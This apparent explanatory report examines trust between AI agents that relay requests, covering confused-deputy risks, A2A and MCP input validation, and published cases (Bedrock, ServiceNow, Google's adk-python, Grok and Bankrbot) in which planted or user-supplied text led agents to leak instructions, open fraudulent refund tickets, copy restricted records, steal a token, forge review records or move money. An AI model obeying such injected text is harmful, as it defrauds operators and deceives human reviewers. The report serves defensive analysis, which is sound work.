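# Trust and input validation when one AI agent instructs another for a possibly malicious user

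## What changes when an agent, and not a person, sends the request?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as reading a customer's record, sending an email or making a payment. Companies now also build agents that pass parts of a job to other agents, each with its own tools. Whoever runs the receiving agent has to decide which instructions it should carry out and what it should check first. Software has usually relied on the user's account for this. A person logs in and requests an action, and the program checks whether that account is allowed to take it. When another agent sends the request, the person may be two or three steps removed from it, and the message may contain no information about them.

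### How one agent calls another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model does the planning. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in as new text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the step between output and action. The model names an operation, such as a transfer of funds, and its parameters, and a separate execution layer sends the call to the service that performs it. So the model itself only produces structured text, which other code acts on to move the money.

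Developers created 177,436 tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects models to tools and data, between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). A rising share of these tools change something in the world rather than only look up information.

An AI agent can use a tool call to instruct another agent. The calling agent receives the user's request and passes work to the called agent, which acts on those instructions. The upstream user, whose request started the chain, usually has no direct contact with the called agent. Microsoft's developer documentation page *Agents as tools* gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Paris and file the expense. The assistant sends "Book a flight to Paris" to a travel-booking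 agent, which searches and books with its own tools and returns one line with a flight number and a price. The assistant then passes that line to an expense-filing agent. Neither specialist receives the user's conversation with the assistant, and the assistant receives none of the specialists' intermediate steps.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes much the same arrangement. A "subagent" starts with none of the parent's conversation and receives only a single prompt string from the parent, unless it is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far. Anthropic advises developers to include in that string any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs.

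Specialist agents are deliberately given short briefs. Microsoft reasons that they do better work this way, because a model chooses badly among dozens of tools and loses focus when its instructions cover too many roles. But a short brief also leaves out facts that nobody thought to include, which can cause mistakes even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who messages a company chatbot about a conference trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books the contractor a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

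Some systems pass on more than a one-line brief. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes calling a specialist as a tool, where a manager agent stays in control, from a handoff, where the specialist takes over the conversation. A handoff includes the entire conversation history by default, according to the documentation for OpenAI's agent toolkit. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, and they report that customer-service systems with a router agent typically forward the full original context. They also found that few organisations outside software development had deliberately connected their agents. The one-line brief is therefore a standard pattern in the toolkits, but it is much less clear how many companies use it where money is at stake.

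### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists what that sequence contains: the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, earlier turns of the dialogue, documents the system has fetched, and the model's own reasoning. Developers use role tags to label each part as coming from the operator, the user, the model or a tool. The tags also indicate priority. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. The model follows this ranking only to the extent that training has made its output depend on the tags.

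Databases once had a weakness that looks similar. In an attack called SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. The fix was a form of query that keeps the user's text separate, so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompts have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

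Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it sits in content the model reads, like the hidden line in the CV. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails, someone with no access to the application can plant text in them, and the user may be the victim. Earlier work had assumed that the user was the attacker.

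Hostile text is harder to trace when one agent calls another. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards the summary to an agent with more privileges. The summary may share no wording with the original text. It appears in the second agent's prompt where a person's request would otherwise be, and Reid and colleagues note that models are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever writes that part of the prompt.

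### The confused deputy

Powerful programs that act on other people's requests caused trouble before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to the compiler's home directory, where it kept a file of statistics on its own use. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

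Hardy could not trace the fault to any one line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler received the licence. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" because it had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority.

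The Tymshare user supplied a file name where the compiler was designed to accept one, and injected nothing. Checking the name alone would not have shown that anything was wrong. Language models add a second difficulty. David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that engineers can repair a compiler like Hardy's, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

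A chain of agents has more parties that can be mistaken for one another. Surapani and colleagues point out that the software that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different. They also distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether the requested action is allowed. A called agent can have proof that a message came from its usual calling agent and still have no information about whether the original user is allowed to have what the message requests.

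### Customer 12 and order 7731

In a hypothetical shop, a public service agent accepts messages from anyone, and a refund agent can pay money out of the shop's account. The service agent calls the refund agent when a refund is due. (This arrangement is ordinary enough that OpenAI's sample code for handoffs includes a triage agent, a billing agent and a refund agent.) Customer 12 requests a $480 refund on order 7731, which belongs to customer 58, and says a supervisor has approved it. The service agent condenses this into one sentence for the refund agent: "Approved refund of $480 for order 7731."

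As a summary this is not bad. The amount is right, the order number is right, and the refund agent has what it needs to make a payment. The sentence has lost three things:

- who asked, since customer 12 appears nowhere in it;
- what that person may do, which for customer 12 does not include claiming money on another customer's order;
- who says the refund was approved, since a claim by the customer has turned into a plain statement of fact.

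The losses compound. Suppose the refund agent looks up order 7731 in the shop's records. The order is real and belongs to customer 58, but the request names no customer, so the agent finds no mismatch. The shop then pays out $480 at the request of someone with no right to the refund, whether the money goes to customer 12 or to customer 58, who didn't ask for it.

Customer 12 is a partly trusted user, meaning one who is entitled to some actions but not others and who may be honest or malicious. The shop cannot turn such users away, because the service agent is there to handle most of their requests, such as finding a parcel or refunding one of their own orders. Customer 12 may not be lying, since people mistype order numbers, and a supervisor may have approved by phone a refund on another order.

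Giving the refund agent the whole conversation would solve part of the problem, because the agent could see the customer's own words and recognise the approval as the customer's claim. But it would also expose the only agent that can pay to everything else the customer typed. The transcript alone would not prove that the writer was customer 12 or that a supervisor had approved anything.

### Where the danger comes from

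The same seven words can reach the refund agent by other routes. Customer 58 may honestly upload a courier's letter about a late parcel, in which somebody else has hidden text that leads the service agent to order a refund the customer never requested. An attacker may have taken over the service agent itself, with no customer involved. Or customer 58 may have asked for the money back and a supervisor agreed. No check based only on the sentence can tell the last case, where the refund should be paid, from the others, because the facts that distinguish them are not in the sentence.

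Muruaga's threat model, a list of what an attacker can do, covers all three dangerous routes: content injected through untrusted data, an agent in the chain that an attacker fully controls, and a malicious user with few privileges who tries to exceed them. Requests arriving by these routes look alike to the receiving agent, but what happens earlier in the chain differs a good deal. Safin and colleagues illustrated this with a chain in which one agent retrieved information, a second (the Validator) approved or rejected the proposed action, and a third carried it out on a database of emails. In one attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without consulting any model. In the other, they left the Validator intact and planted a fabricated approval in a retrieved document. With no further protection, every unsafe action went through under the first attack and none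 under the second.

The first result follows from the set-up, since no check remained. The second is weak evidence about a determined attacker because it comes from one model and one kind of forgery, over 24 unsafe tasks run three times. The planted approvals also led the Validator to block 59% of the legitimate tasks, which in a shop would deny honest customers their refunds.

This section covers malicious users and honest users with hostile documents. Both can do harm without a break-in, even when the service agent's software has not been altered, and any business with a public chat window is exposed to both. A compromised calling agent is a different problem because it could invent the customer's name as easily as the supervisor's approval, so asking it to pass on more information would only produce more forgeries.

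## How has a dangerous request passed through a calling agent in practice?

Security researchers have published three detailed cases in which an unaltered calling agent passed a harmful request to an agent that could act on it. The targets were a chat application on Amazon's cloud, a help desk that runs on ServiceNow's software, and a public code repository at Google. The researchers work for security companies, which have some reason to overstate the danger, but none of the three vendors denied that the attack worked. Their replies addressed points such as whether the customer had turned on a protection and how much damage the attack could have done.

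### A chat user reaches the specialists

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications around language models, lets developers place a supervisor agent over several collaborator agents, each with its own instructions and tools. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tests how much an attacker can do with an ordinary user's access to such an application.

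Bedrock offers two arrangements. In the simpler one, the supervisor reads every request, splits it into subtasks, sends these to the collaborators and assembles their answers. In the other, a small router reads requests first and sends complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor. It sends each simple request straight to the collaborator that suits it, which answers the user directly.

Unit 42's researchers attacked a sample application that Amazon publishes for teaching. The application gives advice on energy use. Under its supervisor agent, one collaborator forecasts consumption, another handles solar panels and a third manages demand at peak hours. The attacker was a legitimate user with access only to the chat window. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. Unit 42 left two protections off: a pre-processing step that classifies requests before the agents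 work on them, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs.

Unit 42's attack had four stages. The first was to find out whether a router or a supervisor read the application's messages first, which Unit 42 did by sending a single message that the two would answer differently. The second was to find out which collaborator agents the supervisor could use. The supervisor's instructions forbade it to reveal its agents or tools, and it withheld the agents' names, but it described what each one was for, and the attacker needed little more than that.

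In the third stage, the attacker has to get a message to a chosen collaborator with the wording intact. Under the plain supervisor arrangement, the supervisor forwarded the message unchanged. With a router, the message only had to resemble a request in the chosen collaborator's specialty, because the router only matches requests to specialists.

In the last stage, the collaborator acts on the message. The solar-panel agent paraphrased its own instructions, and the peak-load agent listed its tools with their purposes, inputs and outputs. Leaks like these mainly help an attacker plan something worse. Unit 42 then got the solar-panel agent to misuse its tool for opening support tickets, which is intended for panel faults that the agent cannot resolve automatically. On the attacker's instructions, the agent opened a fraudulent ticket that awarded the attacker a refund and free credits. The log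 of the tool call contains exactly what the attacker supplied.

This is close to customer 12's refund. The attacker's message supplied both the customer number and the grounds for paying, and both reached the tool unchanged. The tool only produced a ticket, which would lead to a payment only if whoever processes tickets accepted it without checking. If another agent processes them, the ticket becomes one more relayed request. The application is designed to let the user make requests while the supervisor decides what to tell the specialists. That separation failed because, by the end, the user was in effect writing the specialists' instructions.

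Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon's security team pointed to the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, and when the researchers switched it on, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. Enabling it is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution for developers on Bedrock. The result is weaker evidence that the guardrail would stop a determined attacker, because Unit 42 had written its messages for an application without it, and an attacker who is blocked can try different messages. Unit 42 also advises developers to give each agent a narrow task and few permissions, and to make tools check their input strictly. A format check would probably not have caught the fraudulent ticket, which was well enough formed for the tool to accept it.

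### An administrator's agent reads a stranger's ticket

Unlike the Bedrock attacker, who typed into the chat window, the attacker in the ServiceNow case never spoke to an agent. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their IT help desks, and its AI product, Now Assist, comes with ready-made agents for that work. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which secures business software, found that a user with very few rights could get one of these agents to recruit a stronger one. AppOmni published the work in November 2025.

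Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery. Its agents can work together even if no developer has placed them in a common workflow. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, a background component that manages the work asks a second component, the Orchestrator, to search for an agent that can. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, do not know that these components exist. Three default settings make discovery possible:

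- the language model behind the agents supports it, which is true both of ServiceNow's own model, the default, and of the alternative from Azure OpenAI;
- agents that an administrator deploys to the same chat channel join the same team automatically;
- a newly published agent is discoverable by the rest of its team.

The agents' privileges matter as much as these settings. Unless an administrator configures them differently, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation. This is sensible for direct requests, because a clerk can't use an agent to open a restricted record that the clerk couldn't otherwise open. But the agent keeps those privileges when it reads text written by other people.

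Costello deployed several agents, including two that ServiceNow supplies ready-made, to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of the two reads and summarises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update records across many related tables. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. This user opened a ticket with instructions to the agents in its description.

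The attack worked when the administrator had an agent handle the ticket. The ticket-reading agent followed the planted instructions and, through discovery, brought in the record-management agent for the parts it could not do. That agent opened a ticket the low-privileged user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to assign the administrator role to a malicious user and to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on the whole time.

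Hardy's compiler had the same trouble with its two sources of authority. Here the administrator supplied the authority and the ticket's author supplied the purpose, and the agents had no means of keeping the two apart. The access rules on the restricted ticket worked correctly throughout. They refused the low-privileged user and admitted the administrator, under whose name the agents were running. (Which of the two people's permissions ought to have counted is a question about delegation in general.)

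ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News, a security news site, that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options, and that this was what alarmed him. ServiceNow is right, since every setting worked as designed, but its response leaves customers to manage the risk. An administrator who publishes a summarising agent and a record-editing agent to the same channel gives any ticket's author a path to the record editor, probably without having considered it.

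According to AppOmni, the attack succeeds only when the agents' tools run without supervision. In supervised mode, the user reviews each action before it happens, so an administrator who had asked for a summary might notice a request to copy another ticket. AppOmni recommends this mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommends putting agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot find one with powerful tools. Separation limits the damage, but an agent can still be misled into using its own team's capabilities.

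Costello built the deployment himself, so the test shows what the defaults permit but not how many companies run such agents unsupervised. He has said that organisations that do not examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk". That may be true, but AppOmni gives no count of affected customers and sells a product that monitors these agents.

### A bot that counted as a collaborator

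Google's Agent Development Kit is a toolkit for building AI agents. Google develops the Python version publicly on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in the adk-python repository. Anyone can open an issue there to report or request something, or a pull request to propose a code change. Maintainers decide which changes to merge. Workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs when a given event occurs, handle much of the repository's routine work. By mid-2026, several of these workflows contained AI agents.

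In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how a stranger could use a weak agent in this repository to trigger a stronger one. He works for Pillar Security, which published the account in August. The weak agent triaged pull requests from the public. It could read them, look up their details, label them and comment on them. The stronger agents reviewed code or carried out whatever a maintainer asked. Their workflows started only when an account with standing in the project posted a comment in the right form, and the text of that comment became the agent's prompt.

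The gate depended on who had posted the comment. The triage agent posted through adk-bot, an ordinary user account that Google had made a collaborator, which was enough to pass the gate. Anyone who could get the triage agent to post the right comment could start a workflow reserved for trusted people and choose its prompt. A stranger could try this just by opening a pull request.

Lisichkin tested the idea in a copy of the set-up that used his own accounts. At first the triage agent ignored the instructions he had planted in a pull request. After he reworked them, the agent posted the comment, and the restricted workflow started with his text as its prompt. He did not run this chain against Google's repository, but another researcher had already got the live triage agent there to post a harmless marker, which shows that outsiders could influence what it wrote.

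The second agent was supposed to work only through a limited connection to GitHub, but its configuration did not restrict its built-in tools, so it could run commands on the machine that executed the workflow. That machine held an access token, which could not be used to change the code but could be used to edit other people's comments, submit reviews approving a change, dismiss requests for review and alter labels.

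In the attack Lisichkin proposes, the attacker first builds a good reputation with honest contributions, then submits a pull request that hides malicious code among real fixes. Once a maintainer has begun to handle it, the attacker opens a second pull request, which triggers the chain of agents. The agents then falsify the first pull request's record so that a maintainer appears to have requested an automated review that found nothing wrong. A person would still have to merge the change.

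Google accepted the report in June 2026 and hardened the repository, but in July its panel declined to pay a reward and gave Lisichkin an honourable mention instead. The panel reasoned that a maintainer still had to act, because changes do not merge automatically after a bot's review. It does not pay for reports in which compromising the code depends on social engineering, or deceiving a person. The panel was right that nobody could have altered the code by this route alone, but it gave less weight to the purpose of the forged record, which was to deceive the maintainer, the one person left in the process.

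### A second pair of workflows with the same gap

Within days of the first discovery, Google added two more workflows to adk-python, built on a newer agent. One ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and it posted its analysis as adk-bot. The other ran when a trusted project member left a particular comment on an issue. Its agent then wrote code to fix the issue and opened a pull request. The trust check was again based on the account that posted the comment, so an outsider's issue could lead the analysis agent to post the comment that started the fixing agent.

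More was at stake this time because the fixing agent's machine held the long-lived token of the adk-bot account, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. To confine the agent to repository work, Google had written a check in ordinary code that screened each command before it ran. The check rejected any command that contained certain characters or did not begin with one of two programs for managing code and repositories.

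The check was too narrow in three ways. The two permitted programs can do much more than repository work. The check covered commands but not the files that the agent wrote. And the permitted programs already had adk-bot's credentials, so an attacker could misuse the bot's rights through commands that the check was designed to allow. This third problem would remain even if Google had fixed the other two, because the text of a command does not show whose purpose it serves.

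Lisichkin recorded a demonstration in which an instruction planted in an issue led to the theft of the bot's token. He says it is uncertain what a thief could have done with the token. The workflow's settings declared permission to write to the repository, but the agent used the bot's token, whose scope outsiders cannot see and which may not have allowed changes to the main branch.

Google later judged the impact lower than it first appeared, because code goes through an internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. It confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running models, within a project it uses only for managing GitHub. The workflows were gone from the repository by 2 July, and Google reported the flaw fixed on 21 July. When Lisichkin published, Google had not decided whether to pay for this second report.

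### Was this the first real case?

Pillar calls its finding "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. AppOmni's work came nine months earlier and follows the same pattern, in which text from someone with few rights leads one agent to activate a more powerful one. AppOmni's attack used a commercial product's own agents and default discovery settings. Costello built the deployment he attacked, whereas Google was running the vulnerable workflows in public for its own use. This difference matters, but less than "first" suggests, because Lisichkin also ran his original chain in a copy.

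In an incident on the social network X, a dangerous request passed through a chatbot to a payment bot and moved real money. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people in public posts on X. Bankrbot, a payment bot from a company called Bankr, moves cryptocurrency when an account holder tells it to in a post. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that a user showed Grok an encoded message on or just before 4 May 2026. Grok's public reply decoded it into a plain-English payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot then sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, to a wallet outside Grok's control.

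The transfer is recorded on the public blockchain. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement in which Bankr attributed the transfer to a prompt injection that got Grok to issue the instruction. The details are less certain. The original post is no longer online, CryptoSlate could not examine it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* marks nearly every step with "reportedly". The attacker reportedly sent Grok's wallet a membership token beforehand, and CryptoSlate's review indicates that such a token widened what the wallet could transfer.

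Both agents did roughly what their makers had built them to do. Grok decoded a text for someone who asked, and Bankrbot acted on a genuine post from the account that controlled the wallet. Bankr had foreseen the problem. Its developer, 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one model from injecting instructions into another. The company lost that fixed rule when it rewrote the agent, and has since put a stricter one in place. The developer said 80% of the money had come back and the holders of DRB would discuss the rest.

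This happened about a month before Lisichkin reported his finding to Google and three months before Pillar published it. Pillar could reply that Grok and Bankrbot belong to different companies and were never one multi-agent system. In that case its claim may hold, but only for agents that a single organisation runs side by side. Pillar's broader statement that nobody had seen this class of attack in real production systems until then is wrong.

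No published account confirms that criminals have used the Bedrock, ServiceNow or adk-python routes. Lisichkin did send Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made across the repository, but attempts don't establish that anyone broke in. Incident lists can mislead on this point. The OECD's entry *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, whose text is AI-generated, classes the adk-python finding as an incident with actual harm because a researcher had demonstrated the attack paths.

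Criminals also target agents in other ways. SecurityWeek reports on an operator who posed as an AI agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and promoted a malicious add-on with instructions for agents to store the private keys of their crypto wallets unprotected and to buy worthless tokens. The researcher Dan Regalado described this as an active "agent-to-agent attack chain", but it involved no calling agent between a user and a more powerful agent. Among the cases here that did, only the Grok transfer lost someone money outside a test, and most of that money was returned, so there is some doubt about whether to call it a theft.

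### Forwarding, rewording, recruiting and triggering

The relays in these cases failed in four ways, and each failure leaves the operator of the called agent with different things to check.

In forwarding, the calling agent passes on the attacker's words unchanged, as the Bedrock supervisor did. In the shop, the service agent would copy customer 12's message into the refund agent's prompt. Because the hostile text stays intact, a filter at either end can detect it, as Bedrock's guardrail did. Some handoffs forward the text by design because they include the whole conversation.

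Unit 42 had to make sure that the supervisor did not rephrase its message, because paraphrase would have hindered the attack. The attacker in the Grok case depended on rewording, because the encoded post became a usable instruction only once Grok had put it into plain English. Copying the encoded text unchanged might have stopped the transfer. After rewording, the called agent receives a clean, ordinary sentence, and a filter that reads only that sentence may find nothing to block. Rewording also produced the shop's one-line refund request, without any injection. So a developer cannot solve the problem by having agents always paraphrase what they receive, or by having them never do so.

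In recruiting, the calling agent cannot do the harm itself, so it uses another agent that nobody had assigned to the task. ServiceNow's discovery feature made this possible. Suppose the shop also has a parcel-tracking agent that can only read updates from couriers. A security reviewer would reasonably approve it as harmless. If the shop later publishes its refund agent to the same team, with discovery on, an instruction in a courier's update could lead to a payment, even though nobody has changed the tracking agent since the review. An agent's possible effects therefore depend on every other agent it can find, and they can change whenever someone adds one.

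Triggering involves no request from one agent to another. The triage agent in adk-python posted a comment as part of its job, and the comment started a different workflow. Bankrbot similarly acted on public posts, so the Grok transfer combined triggering with rewording. The shop would have the same weakness if its service agent could write notes on an order and an overnight program paid every refund whose notes recorded an approval. A developer who lists the calls between agents would miss this connection.

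Lisichkin recommends preventing agents from triggering other agents with different privileges unless there is a control between them that a prompt injection cannot forge. He also recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow rights, instead of accounts made for people. The gate in adk-python checked only whether a collaborator had posted the comment. This fixed rule correctly identified adk-bot as a collaborator, but the text of the comment came from a stranger.

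## What do agent interfaces say about acceptable input, and who must check it?

Most of the called agents in those cases took their instructions as free text. If an interface specified which requests are valid, the called agent, or ordinary code in front of it, could refuse the rest, including some dangerous ones. Programmers have long written such specifications for other software. For example, they specify that a function that pays refunds takes an order number and an amount, and a call without them fails.

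Two open protocols define interfaces for agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and send each other tasks, but it has almost no rules about which requests are valid. MCP, which connects models to tools, has more, but they would still have allowed customer 12's refund.

### What an agent card contains

An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a file that other agents read to decide whether to send it work. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, written by the A2A Protocol Working Group, the card covers who runs the agent, where to reach it, how to log in, and what skills it has. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the same data definitions, lists eight fields for a skill. The shop's refund agent might fill them in like this:

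| Field | Required | The refund agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | yes | issue-refund |
| Name | yes | Issue refund |
| Description | yes | Refunds a customer's order once the refund has been approved. |
| Tags | yes | refunds, payments, orders |
| Examples | no | "Approved refund of $480 for order 7731." |
| Input modes | no | plain text |
| Output modes | no | plain text |
| Security requirements | no | the shop's login system, with permission for "refunds" |

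None of these fields defines which requests are valid. The description's wording comes closest, because "once the refund has been approved" reads like a condition. But it doesn't specify how a caller can show that the refund was approved, and it doesn't make the refund agent refuse unapproved requests. Tags help other agents search. Examples show requests that should work, but not the limits of what is acceptable.

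Input modes are media types, the standard labels for formats such as plain text, PNG images and JSON, a common format for structured data. An agent that accepts plain text accepts any sentence, and the JSON label doesn't specify the names of the fields an agent expects.

The security requirements list the login methods a caller may use and the scopes it needs. A scope is a label for a kind of action that an access token permits. These requirements are the closest thing to a rule about requests. But the service agent needs the refund scope to pass on honest customers' refund requests, and that scope covers every order, including order 7731.

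The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at". A card therefore mostly advertises what an agent can do, rather than guaranteeing it.

The specification's own sample card, for an imaginary route planner with two skills, shows how loosely a card can describe acceptable input. One skill accepts plain text or JSON, and its examples include a request in English and another in JSON with coordinates and a preference for avoiding ferries. A caller can guess the JSON fields from that example, but not which are required or what other preferences exist. The other skill draws maps and accepts only JSON, yet both of its examples are English sentences. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, has a sample agent whose only skill has the description "Say hi." That is reasonable for an agent that exists to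 test a connection, but its card has every field that A2A requires of a skill.

An agent can offer an extended card to callers that have logged in. This card may list more skills or usage limits, but it describes each skill in the same eight fields. An agent's provider can also sign the card cryptographically, which lets a caller confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it, but does not make the description any more exact.

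### A duty to validate, without a definition

Under A2A, agents "MUST validate all input parameters before processing", where the capitals mark an absolute requirement. The specification's examples of failed validation are a task ID in the wrong format, a missing part of a message and an unsupported content type. In a longer example, a server rejects a page size of 150 results, which exceeds the maximum of 100, and a history length of minus five.

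All of these belong to the envelope. The sentence about order 7731 is in a text field, which is only required to hold text. A developer could validate the sentence by checking its length, and the specification recommends limits on size and complexity. To check that the sentence is a refund request, the developer would need software that can interpret language to some degree, and to check that it is true, they would need the shop's records. Two developers could both claim to follow the validation rule, one by confirming that the message contains some text and the other by looking up who placed the order.

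The form for registering A2A's data format with IANA, which keeps the internet's official lists of such formats, sets a stricter requirement: implementations "MUST sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks". This has a settled meaning for database queries but not for prompts, because, as David C argued, a model has no separate channel for data. A developer can strip out hidden characters and known attack phrases, but that would leave "Approved refund of $480 for order 7731" unchanged, even if no refund had been approved.

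MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a ready-made policy that checks A2A messages against the protocol's schema, which formally defines their format. In the documentation's example, the policy rejects a request that calls an operation by an outdated name. The policy has no configurable parameters, so a shop could not set it to require a customer number.

A2A also leaves each agent to set its own authorisation rules, which may depend on the user's identity, a role, a project, an organisation or any custom logic. A server must authenticate every request and check that the caller is allowed to perform each operation. The specification's detailed requirements mostly concern existing tasks, which a caller may list, read or cancel only if it is entitled to. The specification recommends that agents document their rules, but the card has no field for them beyond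 a general link to documentation. A calling agent can therefore learn from the card how to log in to the refund agent, but not which requests the refund agent would refuse.

A protocol for every kind of agent has to leave out some rules, because a bank and a map service need different ones. It cannot contain a shop's refund policy, for example. But it could have reserved a standard place for each agent to state its own rules.

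### Whose message is it?

Every A2A message must have an ID, some content and a role. The role has two working values, "user" for messages from the client to the server and another for messages in the other direction. The service agent is the client here, so its sentence reaches the refund agent labelled "user", whoever wrote it.

In A2A, the "user" label only records which way a message is travelling. But language models' input formats also use "user" for the person talking to the model, so a developer who passes an A2A message to the refund agent's model will most naturally put it in the user's turn, where the model is trained to treat text as a request to carry out.

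The specification defines an A2A client as something that acts "on behalf of a user or another system", but no standard field identifies that user. The "tenant" field only routes requests when several agents share an address, and the context ID groups messages that belong to one conversation.

That leaves metadata, an optional set of labels and values where a caller can write anything, including "customer: 12". No rule sets the label or requires the refund agent to read it. The service agent's developer could instead add a new field to the message, but the specification advises receivers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so that older software can handle newer messages. A refund agent that followed this advice would ignore the customer's name without reporting an error.

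By design, A2A puts identity in the headers of the web request, along with the access token. The token can identify a person, if the calling agent obtained it on that person's behalf, or only the calling agent. A2A permits both, and choosing between them is a question about delegated permissions. If the service agent logs in as itself, the token gives the refund agent no evidence about customer 12.

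Other interfaces carry more information about who is acting. Reid and colleagues give the example of Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the transaction.

### What a typed schema catches

MCP treats input more like ordinary software does. Each tool declares an input schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a call may contain and the type of value each one takes. If the shop offered refunds as an MCP tool, the declaration might look like this:

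```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500 },
      "approval_ref": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "order_id", "amount_usd", "approval_ref"],
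    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Ordinary code can check a call against this declaration without using a model. It would reject the service agent's request because it has no customer number or approval reference. It would also reject an amount written in words, a refund of $5,000, or a call with an undefined field.

Checking for missing fields is very useful. In a second version of Reid and colleagues' travel example, the chatbot has to fill in a form. The booking agent finds the fields for departure airport and cabin class empty, stops, and has the chatbot ask the contractor. They rank structured handoffs like this among the most effective technical investments an organisation can make in such systems. In one study they cite, about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from agents coordinating badly, for instance by withholding information or failing to ask for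 clarification. They also quote GitHub's engineers, who blame the unreliability of plain-language handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". But this evidence is about honest mistakes, and a check for missing fields won't stop an attacker who fills them all in.

Suppose the service agent fills in customer 12, order 7731, $480 and an approval reference that customer 12 made up. Every field is present and has the right type, and the amount is under the limit, so the call is valid under the schema. The schema contains no information about who placed order 7731 or which approvals exist, so the call would pass even if someone else had placed the order.

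The schema still helps, because it puts the customer number and the order number in named fields. A few lines of code can then look up the order, find that it belongs to customer 58, and refuse the request. If the request were written as a sentence, a model would first have to work out which customer was asking, if the sentence mentioned one.

But it matters who fills in the fields. A model that needs a customer number for order 7731 may look up the order and enter 58. The call is then valid and matches the shop's records, but it is wrong about who asked. This is more likely when the two protocols are combined in the usual way, described in the A2A specification, where an agent receives a task through A2A and then uses MCP to reach the tools it needs. The refund agent receives free text, and its model turns that text into a typed call. Only the call is checked against the schema, not the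 service agent's message. If the message omitted the customer, the refund agent's model can supply a number, and the call won't show that the number was missing from the message.

The schema can also reintroduce free text. If the shop adds a notes field, that field will accept any string, including instructions aimed at whatever agent reads the refund record next.

### What a fuller contract would state

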